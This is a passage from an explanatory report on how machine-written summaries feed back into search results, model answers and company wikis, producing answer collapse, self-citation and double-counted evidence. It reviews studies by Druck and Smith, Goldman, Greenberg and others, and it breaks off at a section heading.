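BM25 favoured the synthetic pages in Yu and colleagues' experiment but leaned towards human text in Dai and colleagues' study, because the models wrote different kinds of text. Dai and colleagues' model reworded one passage at a time without extra keywords, while Yu and colleagues' model merged several pages and added keywords, which BM25 rewards. Yu and colleagues did not test pages that people had written to the same instructions, or synthetic pages without the added keywords, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of machine authorship from the effects of merging and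 keyword use. An ordinary office summary without added keywords might displace its sources more slowly.

Citations shifted toward synthetic pages even more than search results did. At round 10, these pages filled 68% of BM25's top ten but received 77% of the citations. The same model wrote the pages and the answers, so a preference for its own text could have contributed, but a merged page may simply be easier to answer from.

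Accuracy stayed flat even though the synthetic pages were better than the pages they replaced, at least by the study's own test. The judge found the correct answer in 66.8% of them, compared with 51.7% of the originals. The flat accuracy therefore doesn't quite mean that machine text did no harm, or that some loss of quality was too small to show up. Merging pages can raise the share with correct answers without any new research, since an article drawn from three pages can be correct even if only one of them has the answer.

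Better synthetic pages did little to improve the final answers, probably because the answering model already had the ten original pages they were assembled from. The model could often find the right answer if even one original contained it, and a synthetic page was unlikely to supply an answer that was missing from all ten.

By round 20, about eight of the top ten results were mixtures of the original pages, so a mistake in one original could appear in many results.

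In a separate condition with deliberately misleading pages, BM25 gave them up to 24% of the top ten places, while the GPT-5-nano ranker excluded nearly all of them.

The main experiment measures how quickly synthetic pages displace their sources, but it does not test whether errors grow over generations. GPT-5-nano wrote every synthetic page, including those added in round 20, directly from the originals, so no page was more than one rewrite away from the web. Testing for error growth would require the model to write its next batch from the search results, which were about 80% synthetic by then.

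## Why models cite their own earlier answers

Once the buyer's purchasing memo is in the company wiki, the next person who asks about the pump may get an answer that uses the assistant's own earlier answer as a source. The memo is then a self-authored reference, which is a retrieved document that the answering model wrote from its own earlier answer. A search may return ten passages, but a single one can supply most of an answer. The model has no memory of writing the memo, and the passage usually arrives without an author's name, so if the model favours it, the reason must be its content or wording.

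### A model fed its own answers

Druck and Smith tested what happens when a model keeps retrieving such references. They used 1,019 questions that have no single right answer. Most were "entity questions", which compare named things, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco. The rest were "editorial questions", such as requests for advice on personal branding. For each question, they collected web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited in January 2026.

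In each round, the model answers the question ten times from the references in its prompt. It then expands one or more of those answers into online articles, under an instruction not to change the answer, and the articles become references for later rounds. The three simulations add them in different ways:

| Simulation | What happens in each round | Maximum rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Replace All | New articles replace every reference | 10 |
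| Replace One | One new article replaces one original page, until none are left | 20 |
| Search | One new article joins a pool with the original pages, and a search picks the ten best chunks | 30 |

Search is the most realistic of the three setups because the original pages stay available and an article enters the prompt only if the search selects it over other results. In the other two, the researchers put the articles in the prompt themselves.

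One of the questions, about the live video site Twitch, was "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" GPT-5.2 first answered it ten times from six web pages. Kai Cenat appeared in all ten answers, xQc in five and Squeezie in two. Druck and Smith then ran Replace One. By round 5, every streamer appeared either in all ten answers or in none. xQc was in all ten, and Ninja, whom the early answers had often included, was in none. The answers stayed collapsed for the rest of the run.

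For entity questions, a round counts as collapsed when all ten answers name exactly the same things. For editorial questions, GPT-5.2 compares pairs of answers, and the round counts as collapsed when it judges every pair it checks to be paraphrases. By these definitions, 1,216 of 1,528 runs (79.6%) ended in collapse. The table gives the share of questions that had collapsed in the first round, before any self-authored article arrived, and in the last:

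| Simulation | Model | Entity questions | Editorial questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% → 88% | 30% → 91% |
| Replace One | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% → 88% | 21% → 95% |
| Replace One | Gemini 3 Pro | 3% → 80% | 7% → 69% |
| Replace One | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% → 92% | 11% → 98% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 Chat | 2% → 77% | 32% → 75% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 | 7% → 74% | 8% → 83% |

These rates imply that about 8% of all runs had collapsed at the start, so the headline figure slightly overstates the effect of the new articles. The editorial measure is also lenient, because GPT-5.2 checks only 10 of the 45 possible pairs of answers. If five of the 45 pairs differed, a random sample of ten would miss all five about 27% of the time. The entity results are therefore more convincing, although they ignore any differences in the answers' claims about those entities.

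As a control, Druck and Smith ran the process without adding self-authored references. They report that collapse did not occur and that answers varied only as much as random sampling would predict, but they give no figures. This suggests that repeating the question alone does not cause collapse. The control doesn't test whether adding articles by another model or a person would cause it.

Collapse here means that answers become alike, and a collapsed answer can still be true. There is no correct list of the best streamers, and Druck and Smith left out factual questions because good answers to those should agree from the start. The experiment therefore shows that buyers might stop hearing different views of the pump, but not whether the assistant's verdict on it would become less accurate.

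The simulations also leave out the documents that people would keep publishing. A Search run can add about 30 articles on one question to a pool that may have started with five pages. Few topics on the web would fill up with one model's answers that quickly, though a small company wiki might. Druck and Smith say they have not proved that collapse is already happening in commercial systems, which may have safeguards outsiders cannot see.

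Both authors work for Graphite, a search-marketing company. Graphite's own version of the study, *AI Search Collapse*, describes entity questions as the type that marketers target. The company helps clients appear in AI answers, so it has an interest in showing that a single article can change those answers. The raw data are public, so others can check the results, but no independent replication or detailed critique appears to have come out as a preprint by early October 2026.

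### How one article can change every answer

In Replace One, a single self-authored article among five to ten references raised the share of collapsed entity questions from 3% to 22.8%. Replacing every reference at once raised it to 28.7%, which is not much more. For editorial questions, the share after one round was 50.9% when one reference was replaced and 64.9% when all were.

Models may cite their own earlier answers partly because they exaggerate whatever is common in their sources. For questions with ten references, Druck and Smith compared the number of references that mentioned an item with the number of answers, out of ten, that did. Items generally appeared in more answers than references, and the number of answers levelled off once about five references mentioned the item. A streamer mentioned on half of the pages could therefore appear in nearly every answer. An article written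 from one of those answers then adds another mention of the streamers that answer named, but none of those it left out.

Much of the rest depends on chance. In Replace One and Search, each new article comes from one of the ten answers, so a streamer who appears in five of them has an even chance of getting into the article. When Druck and Smith ran the Twitch question nine times, different streamers survived each time. Items that appeared in few of the first answers were the most likely to disappear, but even those in all ten dropped out about 7% to 10% of the time. In a run about the best video games, *Half-Life* was in every answer in round 1 and in none by round 10. So the final list is a poor guide to what the original pages agreed on.

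Questions whose first answers named many different items were somewhat more resistant to collapse. The correlation between the number of distinct items and eventual collapse was −0.34, which accounts for only about 12% of the variation.

Smaller chunks also led to less collapse in the Search simulation. Druck and Smith think this supports the idea that self-authored articles are influential because they give a direct and complete answer. A small chunk contains only part of that answer, so the model also has to draw on other pages.

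### Self-preference or a better fit?

To find out why the new articles had so much influence, Druck and Smith looked at citations in the second round of Replace One, when each prompt contained one self-authored article among the original pages. They used GPTZero, a commercial detector, to sort the originals into human-written and machine-written pages. The citation rates were:

| Type of reference | Citation rate |
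|---|---|
| Self-authored article | 38.9% |
| Machine-written original | 9.4% |
| Human-written original | 7.4% |

Machine authorship alone made little difference. That fits the first-round results, in which about 40% of the original pages for entity questions were already machine-written but only 3% of the questions had collapsed.

Self-authored articles were cited more often than originals of similar rated quality. GPT-5.2 scored every reference from 1 to 5 on eight qualities and rated the self-authored articles higher on most of them, above all for answering the question directly. Druck and Smith therefore compared only references with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance. Among these, the citation rate was 38.2% for the 75 self-authored articles and 13.3% for the 118 originals. In a regression that controlled for all eight scores, self-authorship added 26 percentage points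 to the citation rate (95% interval 23 to 29), while machine authorship had no measurable effect.

Quality scores therefore explain only a small part of the gap, but a five-point scale is too coarse to be conclusive. The article expands an answer the model just drew from the same pages, so it may support nearly every point the model is about to make, while an original page may support only two or three. Both can still score 5 for relevance. Druck and Smith acknowledge that they cannot separate a preference for the article's content, which matches how the model would answer anyway, from a preference for its style.

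*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) distinguishes a model's preference for its own text over a person's from its preference for its own text over another model's. Only the second can show that a model favours its own writing in particular. The machine-written originals in Druck and Smith's study provide a rough comparison, but nobody knows which models wrote them, and they were not written to answer the exact question in the prompt.

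Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, examined a cleaner comparison. He reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models described the same products, research papers and films. The same five models then chose between each machine-written description and a human one. Żatuchin, who is affiliated with a university and the company Rankfor.AI, modelled the share of choices that went to the machine text as

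y = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ · [i = j] + e

Here μ is a baseline, aᵢ is the general appeal of writer i's text, bⱼ is chooser j's general liking for machine text, and e is noise. The term γ applies only when the writer and chooser are the same model, so it measures a model's extra preference for its own text. For products, models chose their own descriptions over human ones 78.8% of the time and chose other models' descriptions over human ones 77.5% of the time. Across all three datasets, γ was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6.

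All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones, in 77% to 95% of cases. They therefore favored machine-written text but showed no clear preference for their own. An own-text advantage of 26 points would have been easy to see in these data. However, the models were older, and choosing a product is a different task from citing a source. The comparison makes it less likely that recognition of a familiar style explains most of Druck and Smith's result, but does not rule it out.

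Experiments with question answering suggest that models cite their own earlier answers because those answers fit the question. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of passages and checked which one each model used. When the machine passage was a rewording of the human one, GPT-3.5 chose its own version 57% to 59% of the time. Llama 2 did so 52% of the time on one question set and 41% on the other. But when GPT-3.5 chose between human passages and passages written specifically to answer the question, it picked the purpose-written ones 86% and 75% of the time. Purpose-written passages are much closer to Druck and Smith's articles than rewordings are. Llama 2 showed no consistent preference for them (38% and 57%), and this part of the test used only 100 passages from each set.

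The same study's results on facts are somewhat reassuring. Given a true human passage and its own false version, each model used the true one 67% to 81% of the time. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict this. There, each question came with a Wikipedia passage and a passage the model had written, and only one led to the right answer. When the Wikipedia passage was the correct one, GPT-4 answered only 18% of a set of Google search questions correctly, even though it had answered all of them correctly from that passage alone.

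The difference probably comes from how the false passages were made. Chen, Jin and colleagues replaced the right answer in a reworded human passage with a wrong one, so both passages fitted the question about equally well. Tan and colleagues let the model write freely in response to the question. The resulting passages shared more words with the question, and models relied on them most when the difference in overlap was large.

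Completeness also affected which passage the models followed. A retrieved passage often begins or ends in the middle of a topic, while a generated one is complete. Tan and colleagues removed this advantage by having the models write longer passages and then cutting them to length. They measured preference on a scale from −1 (always follows the retrieved passage) to 1 (always follows the generated one). On Google search questions, cutting the passages lowered GPT-3.5's score from 0.75 to 0.48 and Llama 2 13B's from 0.61 to 0.22. On trivia questions, GPT-3.5's score hardly changed.

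In the same experiment, models usually followed their own passages more than another model's. Żatuchin's reanalysis found that this preference was large, but that models from the same family (GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, or the two sizes of Llama 2) favoured each other's text almost as much on average. He adds that a passage written from memory tends to repeat the answer the model would already give, so the model may prefer it just because the answers match. Tan and colleagues had partly tested this by removing every case in which the model's answer without documents matched either passage's answer. The preference for generated text stayed about the same.

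Studies of models that grade answers also disagree about how much self-preference is real. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews the dispute and concludes that measurement flaws may explain most reported cases, such as when a strong model prefers its own answer because it is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) used models of matching ability to correct for uncertainty in the grading. The correction removed almost all of the measured self-preference on a mathematics test, but 7 of 11 models still showed it on a broad multiple-choice test. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the effect shrank in some comparisons of similar quality but never disappeared.

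Style probably has some influence on whether models cite their own earlier answers. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), replacing a few words with synonyms changed a model's verdict more when it judged its own answer than when it judged answers by two other models. The edits barely altered quality, so the model seems to have responded to its own habits of wording.

Together, these studies suggest that a model cites its earlier answer mainly because the answer fits the question so well, and to a lesser extent because the wording is familiar. Two experiments that Druck and Smith list as possible future work could test this directly. One would give a model's articles to a different model, and the other would give a model an article in its own style that reaches a different conclusion. The results would also help decide whether a label needs to name the model that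 wrote a text.

### Different models, one store

If fit matters more than authorship, models from different companies could also converge when they read one another's answers. Wang, Pang and colleagues simulated this in *LLM Web Dynamics* (2025) with three small models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral. The shared store started with 20 posts about cryptocurrencies (7 positive, 7 neutral and 6 negative). In each round, every model read a random half of the store and wrote 40 one-sentence answers about the future of Bitcoin. One answer from each model then went into the store.

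At first, the models' answers covered different topics. Llama's sample answer predicted that the price would stay around $30,000 until the Federal Reserve announced its decision on interest rates. DeepSeek's was about companies such as PayPal and Tesla, and Mistral's mentioned regulation and new digital currencies. After 60 rounds, all three predicted growing mainstream adoption and mentioned institutions, regulators, a larger user base, market volatility and security concerns. The price and the company names no longer appeared. The overall distance between the models' average answers fell from more than 20 to about 5.

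By then, 180 of the 200 texts in the store were machine-written. The models read a random selection, so a search engine's preference for machine text cannot explain the result. The three models contributed equally, so none read only its own work. If two companies' assistants draw on the same wiki, checking one against the other is therefore a weaker test than it seems.

The experiment covers one question and one run, and it has no comparison in which the store grows with human posts instead. Each model read 10 texts at the start and about 100 at the end. Two random samples of 100 posts resemble each other more than two samples of 10 do, so some convergence might have occurred even if people had written every post.

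Wang and colleagues support the result with a mathematical argument about a much simpler system. Each "model" is a fixed set of bell curves, and only the weight it gives to each curve can change. In every round, the models draw k points from a shared store and adjust their weights. Under the paper's approximations, the expected difference between two models' weights shrinks in each round by a factor of

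(1 − 1/k)ᵏ

which approaches 1/e, or about 0.37, as k grows. After five rounds, less than 1% of the original difference would remain. The derivation assumes that the store starts empty, so it describes models that read only one another's output and says little about how far a lasting supply of human documents would slow the process.

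## Why copies of one source look like independent confirmation

When three assistants that read the same wiki all call the pump unreliable, a buyer may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation, even though all three answers come from one series of trials.

### When agreement is evidence

Ludwig Wittgenstein described the mistake in §265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A man is unsure whether he remembers a train's departure time correctly, so he recalls how the timetable page looked. Wittgenstein objects that the remembered page cannot confirm the remembered time unless the man can check his memory of the page. Otherwise he is like someone who buys "several copies of the morning paper" to make sure the news is true. The passage is about memory, but the comparison applies equally well to testimony.

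In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked whether a layperson should side with the larger group when experts disagree. One of his examples is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are therefore exactly as reliable as the guru, but once the layperson knows his view, a follower's agreement is no further reason to accept it.

Goldman proves this with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing it if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. When two people, X and Y, both assert a claim H, their combined ratio is

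[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)]

The bracket on the right measures what Y adds for someone who already knows X's opinion. A blind follower agrees with X whether H is true or false, so the bracket is 1/1 and multiplying by it changes nothing. The same holds for someone who repeats X only 40% of the time, provided the rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

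A second source adds evidence only if it is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when it is wrong. It can do this by having separate access to the facts, as a second eyewitness or a scientist running a separate experiment does, or by examining the first source's reasons and disagreeing if they are bad. For example, a wiki memo that repeats a figure from a test report adds evidence if its author checked the report against the raw logs and would have corrected an error, but a summary adds none if its writer would have repeated a wrong figure as readily as a right one.

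Reports count as separate evidence if the truth of the claim is the only thing that links them, a condition known as conditional independence. Two careful engineers will often agree simply because they tested the same kind of pump, and their reports can still meet this condition. Two reports that meet it can be stronger evidence than a hundred that all repeat one other report.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people can assume sources are independent until they have a reason to doubt it. Goldman replied that this is a poor default because experts in a field so often learn from the same people. It is an even worse default in a company wiki, where overviews, FAQs and release notes exist to restate other documents.

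A language model's repetition of a claim could provide more evidence than a blind follower's, because the model could drop claims that conflict with what it learned in training. If it repeated 90% of true claims but only 60% of false ones, a claim's appearance in its summary would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which is weak evidence that the claim is true. The benefit would be smallest for facts the model could not have learned in training, such as the results of a company's own pump trials.

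### The arithmetic of double counting

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that a pump has a design fault. The buyer then reads a test report of the fault, and such a report is four times as likely if the fault exists as if it does not. The buyer's odds start at 1 to 9. Multiplying by 4 gives 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%.

Suppose the search also returns three faithful summaries of the report. A buyer who treats all four documents as independent evidence multiplies the odds by 4 four times, which gives 256 to 9, or about 97%. The right answer is still 31%, because each summary's ratio is 1 once the buyer has the report. Even if the search returned only the three summaries, counting them separately would give 88%.

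Real summaries also contain errors. Suppose the test report is right 80% of the time, whether or not the fault exists, which gives the same ratio of 4. Suppose too that each summary has a 5% chance of reversing the conclusion. If the fault exists, a summary then asserts it with probability

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77

If the fault does not exist, the probability is 0.23. The summary's likelihood ratio is therefore 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3.

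The table covers a chain of summaries, each based only on the one before it, in which every document reports the fault. Unlike the earlier formula for repeated rewriting, this calculation allows a second reversal to undo the first.

| Newest document | How often it is right | Its likelihood ratio | Probability of a fault, from this document alone | Probability if the buyer counts every document so far |
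|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test report | 80% | 4.0 | 31% | 31% |
| Summary | 77% | 3.3 | 27% | 60% |
| Summary of the summary | 74% | 2.9 | 24% | 81% |
| One more summary | 72% | 2.6 | 22% | 92% |

A buyer who reads the whole chain should stay at 31%, because the test report contains all the evidence. A buyer who counts each document as independent confirmation would reach 92%, although the newest document alone would justify only 22%.

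Extra summaries help a little if the report is missing. If three models summarise it separately and make unrelated errors, their agreement makes it very unlikely that they reversed what it stated. The correct combined ratio is then just under 4, which brings the buyer back to 31%. Multiplying the three ratios would wrongly give 81%. However many summaries agree, the correct ratio never exceeds 4, because the summaries are evidence only of what the report stated.

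Many sources overlap only in part, as when two engineers run their own trials but use the same faulty thermometer. For measurements whose errors follow a normal distribution with equal variance and a correlation of ρ, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite the standard result that k sources are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, four sources are worth 1.6 and no number of them is worth more than 2. Exact copies have a ρ of 1, so any number of them is worth one.

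Counting each source only once can discard real evidence. Shao and colleagues built puzzles in which two sources each issue three reports, and every report is right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source provided as much evidence as 1.7 independent reports when their errors had a correlation of 0.3, and as much as three when their errors were unrelated. For the puzzles with unrelated errors, the researchers told Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to count only the earliest report from each source. Both models complied in all 744 puzzles, and their probabilities went from almost exactly right to typically off by about 21 percentage points. The instruction suits verbatim copies, but it can do harm when reports under the same source name are separate observations.

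### Whether models count copies

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested whether language models make this mistake. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, so the models had nothing to go on except the news reports in the prompt. Each model then judged whether each claim was true. The table shows how often the models accepted the false claims:

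| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they are one wire story | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two small models accepted far more claims after three copies than after one report. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted nearly every claim after one report, and the rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro was too small to rule out chance. When phi4 could also answer "unsure", its acceptance rate still rose from 33% after one report to 96% after three copies, so forcing a yes-or-no answer did not cause the effect.

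With ten copies, Llama's acceptance fell back to 44% and phi4's to 50%, so the models were not doing anything like the multiplication above. The apparent variety of publishers also mattered, since Llama accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet. A wiki can create the same false variety by showing the overview under the manager's name and the purchasing memo under the buyer's.

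Gemini 2.5 Pro responded strongly to the note about the shared wire story, but less so when the wording varied. When the note described three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro still accepted 36% of claims, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 97%. These are small or older models judging claims about fictional people, so the percentages are not estimates for current assistants.

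The models were less likely to accept new claims about facts they had learned in training, but they were no better at telling true claims from false ones. For these facts, phi4 accepted 24% of false claims after three copies and 20% of genuine updates. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 16% of the false claims and 11% of the updates. Their agreement with a new report about a familiar fact was close to what Goldman calls non-discriminating, meaning that they were about as likely to accept the report whether it was true or false.

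Copies do much less harm when the model can simply look up the answer. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) compared answers drawn from one document with answers drawn from up to five copies or paraphrases of it. Correctness barely changed. The largest significant shifts were below four percentage points, and they went in both directions. Double counting does most of its harm by affecting how confident a model or its reader becomes, which the test did not measure.

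Adding more models does not solve the problem if they all read the same material. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), groups of agents that read a shared feed accepted a rumour more than half the time under majority voting, even when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that three agents sharing a retrieval corpus may supply much less information than their three separate messages suggest.

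### Data incest and two remedies

Engineers met the same problem when they connected sensors into networks. Suppose radar station A reports a possible aircraft to stations B and C. B and C each add their own observation and send a combined report to a control centre. A's sighting then reaches the centre twice, once inside each report. Engineers call this data incest or rumour propagation.

Suppose A's sighting has a likelihood ratio of 4, and B's and C's own observations each have a ratio of 2. B and C each multiply their own ratio by A's and send the centre 8. If the centre multiplies the two reports, it gets 64, which turns a 10% prior into 88%. Counting A's sighting only once gives the correct ratio, 4 × 2 × 2 = 16, which turns the same prior into 64%. The centre can correct the error by dividing by A's ratio once, but only if it knows that both reports include A's sighting and what A's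 ratio was.

People can double-count their own opinions. *Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks* (2014) describes a customer who reviews a restaurant and later reviews it again on the same site. If other reviewers read the first review, their ratings partly reflect it, so a customer who treats those ratings as independent counts the first visit twice. The same double-counting occurs when the assistant retrieves the purchasing memo.

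One remedy is to track the path of every report. Hamdi and Krishnamurthy (2013), in *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks*, represent the exchanges between agents as a graph whose arrows run forward in time. Their algorithm uses the graph to remove repeated contributions from the shared estimate. This works only for some networks, and they prove which communication patterns allow it. Building such a graph for a wiki would require every summary to list the documents its writer used. A search system could then group documents by original source.

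If nobody recorded the paths, engineers can use covariance intersection, a cautious way to combine two estimates whose overlap is unknown. Each estimate comes with a variance, a measure of its uncertainty. For a single quantity, the combined variance V follows from

1/V = ω/V₁ + (1 − ω)/V₂

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two estimates that both have a variance of 1. If they were independent, combining them would reduce the variance to 0.5. Covariance intersection leaves it at 1 for any weight, because the second estimate might be a copy of the first.

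Covariance intersection can still reduce overall uncertainty when each estimate is more precise in a different direction. Suppose one radar has a variance of 1 from east to west and 4 from north to south, while another has the reverse. With equal weights, the method gives a variance of 1.6 in both directions. Treating the radars as independent would give 0.8, which could be far too low.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, recommends the method for cases such as separate trackers whose shared errors nobody has measured. *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) explains that the combined estimate is guaranteed to be safe only if neither input understates its uncertainty. If a summary has already changed "may" to "is", the method will not restore the lost uncertainty.

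The buyer could apply a similar rule and average the logarithms of the likelihood ratios instead of adding them. Four documents with a ratio of 4 would then give a combined ratio of 4 and a probability of 31%, which is right for copies. Four independent tests would also give 31%, although they justify 97%. *State Estimation* (2026) describes the same problem with covariance intersection, which treats all sources as fully correlated and so cannot use any independent information they contain. A company that records where its documents came from can avoid this loss.

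### Circular citation among people

Scientists have built false consensus without language models. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, examined the claim that muscle fibres in patients with the muscle disease inclusion body myositis produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein then injures the fibres. He collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and the 675 citations they used to support their statements about it.

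Only a few of the papers contained relevant experiments. Four well-known ones, all from the same laboratory, supported the claim. Two of those four probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other. Six other papers had results that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of these six, from independent laboratories, found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of 35 patients. Yet the supportive experiments received 94% of the 214 citations to all these data.

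Reviews amplified the claim without adding evidence. Greenberg found that 63% of citation paths, the chains that lead from one paper to the next, passed through a single review, and 95% passed through four reviews from one research group. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold and the number of supportive paths 777-fold. Paths multiply this quickly because a new paper that cites a popular review inherits every path behind it, so their number is a poor measure of how many experiments support the claim.

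Some authors also changed the claim as they repeated it. One paper suggested that β amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it while stating as fact that the deposits come first. Another paper had found no amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, but three later papers cited it as confirmation.

Greenberg then simulated a literature in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical findings available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers became authorities. His study covers one claim, but surgeons have since reported a similar pattern. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a network of 51 follow-up studies on removing tumours that have spread to the lungs. Their authors cited one another heavily, while an article that questioned whether the operation works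 received two citations.

Wikipedia can end up citing an article that took its claim from Wikipedia. In 2014, someone anonymously added to the page on the British comedian Dave Gorman that he had taken a career break to hitchhike around the Pacific Rim. When an editor questioned the claim, another cited a newspaper article, but that article had appeared after the Wikipedia edit. Gorman denied the story on his television show in 2016.

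Such errors can survive even when the right answer is easy to find. In 2009, a Wikipedia editor gave 1991 as the release year of the Casio F-91W watch, and the BBC repeated the date in 2011. People who contacted primary sources were repeatedly told 1989, but the BBC's reputation made the wrong date hard to remove. Editors restored the right year only after a local television station covered the dispute in 2019.

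### What machine writing changes

These cases support a fair objection that machine-written summaries only continue an old habit. News organisations copied one another long before chatbots were common. Metales and colleagues searched 200,000 news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because many matching articles were not in the sample. In a labelled subset, most of the genuine links came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication, all normal business arrangements.

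Machine writing makes copying much easier and faster. The papers in Greenberg's network appeared over about 15 years, and each needed authors and a journal. The false Casio date took two years to reach the BBC. A small model can quickly write 20 articles from the same ten web pages, as Yu and colleagues' experiment showed, and a buyer can turn an assistant's answer into a memo within minutes. A knowledge store can therefore fill with copies that agree with each other before anyone has had time to check the original.

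Different wording removes one of the easiest clues that two texts share a source. Metales and colleagues took 200 news articles and edited them as newspapers edit agency copy, by deleting the credit and first line and cutting the end. Software that compares five-word sequences linked 92% of these reprints to their originals. The researchers then asked phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite the same articles as another newspaper might report them. The software linked none of these rewrites to their originals.

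A method that looks for new facts instead of shared phrases did better. It measures how many of the people, places and organisations named in an article are missing from an earlier one on the same event. This separated the machine rewrites from 100 independent reports almost perfectly. However, it identified only 17% of the real news articles that shared a source, so a shared source can be hard to detect in human writing too. Rewording a document used to take someone's time, but now it happens by default whenever a model writes a summary.

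Greenberg could trace the amyloid claim back to four papers from one laboratory because scientific papers list their references. The manager's overview lists none, and the buyer's memo links only to the overview. An auditor who finds both in the wiki would have to work out from the text alone that they rest on the same 40 trials, and the summaries have dropped the figures that would have shown this.

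## How errors build up in notes that a model keeps rewriting

In the pump example, people decide what to save. Other systems leave that to the model, which writes notes, reads them before its next task and rewrites them afterwards. Many AI agents have a memory of this kind. An "LLM wiki", a set of linked pages that a model maintains for a person or a team, works similarly.

Researchers call this rewriting consolidation. The model turns stored records into shorter, more general notes, which replace the records or are stored alongside them. Each rewrite may start from a version that an earlier rewrite damaged.

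### Wikis that a model maintains

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the LLM wiki in a short text in April 2026. He complained that in ordinary RAG, the model has to rediscover the same knowledge for every question. In his pattern, the user puts source documents in a "raw" folder, and the model reads them in advance but never changes them. The model writes summaries and topic pages from these documents, links the pages and updates them when new documents arrive. The user rarely writes a page, but can file a good answer from the model as a new one. The model answers questions from the pages and occasionally checks the wiki for contradictions and gaps.

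The raw folder gives this pattern an advantage over the engineering firm's wiki, where the overview sits beside the test report as if both were the same kind of evidence. Its weakness is that users can file the model's answers as new pages. If the model answers that the pump is unreliable and the user files that answer, the next question about pumps may bring up the new page along with pages written directly from the test report. The answer is now treated as a source, although the raw folder contains no new evidence. Links back to the raw documents help only if someone follows them, and the wiki saves effort because the model can usually answer without following them.

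The periodic check can miss this error too. If the model compares pages with one another, it will find contradictions, but "fails in the cold" and "is unreliable" do not contradict each other. To catch the error, the model would have to compare both pages with the test report, which means repeating much of the reading the wiki was supposed to save.

The experiments below test agent memories instead of wikis, but these memories go through the same cycle of writing, reading and rewriting.

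### From 19 solved puzzles to about 10

ARC-AGI is a collection of puzzles in which the solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, given a few examples. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without notes. They gave the model the correct solutions, had it write general lessons, and tested it on the same 19 puzzles with those lessons in its prompt.

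When the model wrote its notes from all the solutions in a single update, it still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds of refreshing the notes. When it instead updated the notes after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 10 of 19 puzzles (52.6%) by the tenth round. In the paper's abstract, 54% is the share of puzzles the model failed, but in the main text it is the share the model still solved, which fits the plotted results better.

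Bad experience cannot explain the fall, because the notes came from correct solutions to the same puzzles used in the test. Repetition alone does not explain it either, since 50 rounds of updates did no harm when the model could see all the solutions at once, much as if it were rewriting a summary from the original source each time.

Nineteen puzzles is a small test, so Zhang and colleagues also ran the process ten times on a larger set of 33 tasks that the model could solve without notes:

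| Notes in the prompt | Average accuracy | Tasks solved in at least one of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After 1 round of updates | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After 10 rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The score in the first row is perfect partly because the team chose tasks the model had already solved. A task it solves one time in ten has a 35% chance of going unsolved in ten new attempts, so some of the drop to 22 could be bad luck. This selection cannot explain the later fall in average accuracy from 55.1% to 38.5%, because both figures come from runs with notes on the same tasks.

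After the first round, average accuracy had fallen by only about three points, but the model failed a third of the tasks in all ten runs. To keep the average that high, it must have solved the other 22 tasks about 83% of the time. The early notes seem to have made it more dependable on some tasks and unable to solve others. A wiki owner who checked only overall answer quality at that stage would have seen little wrong.

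### Gains first, losses later

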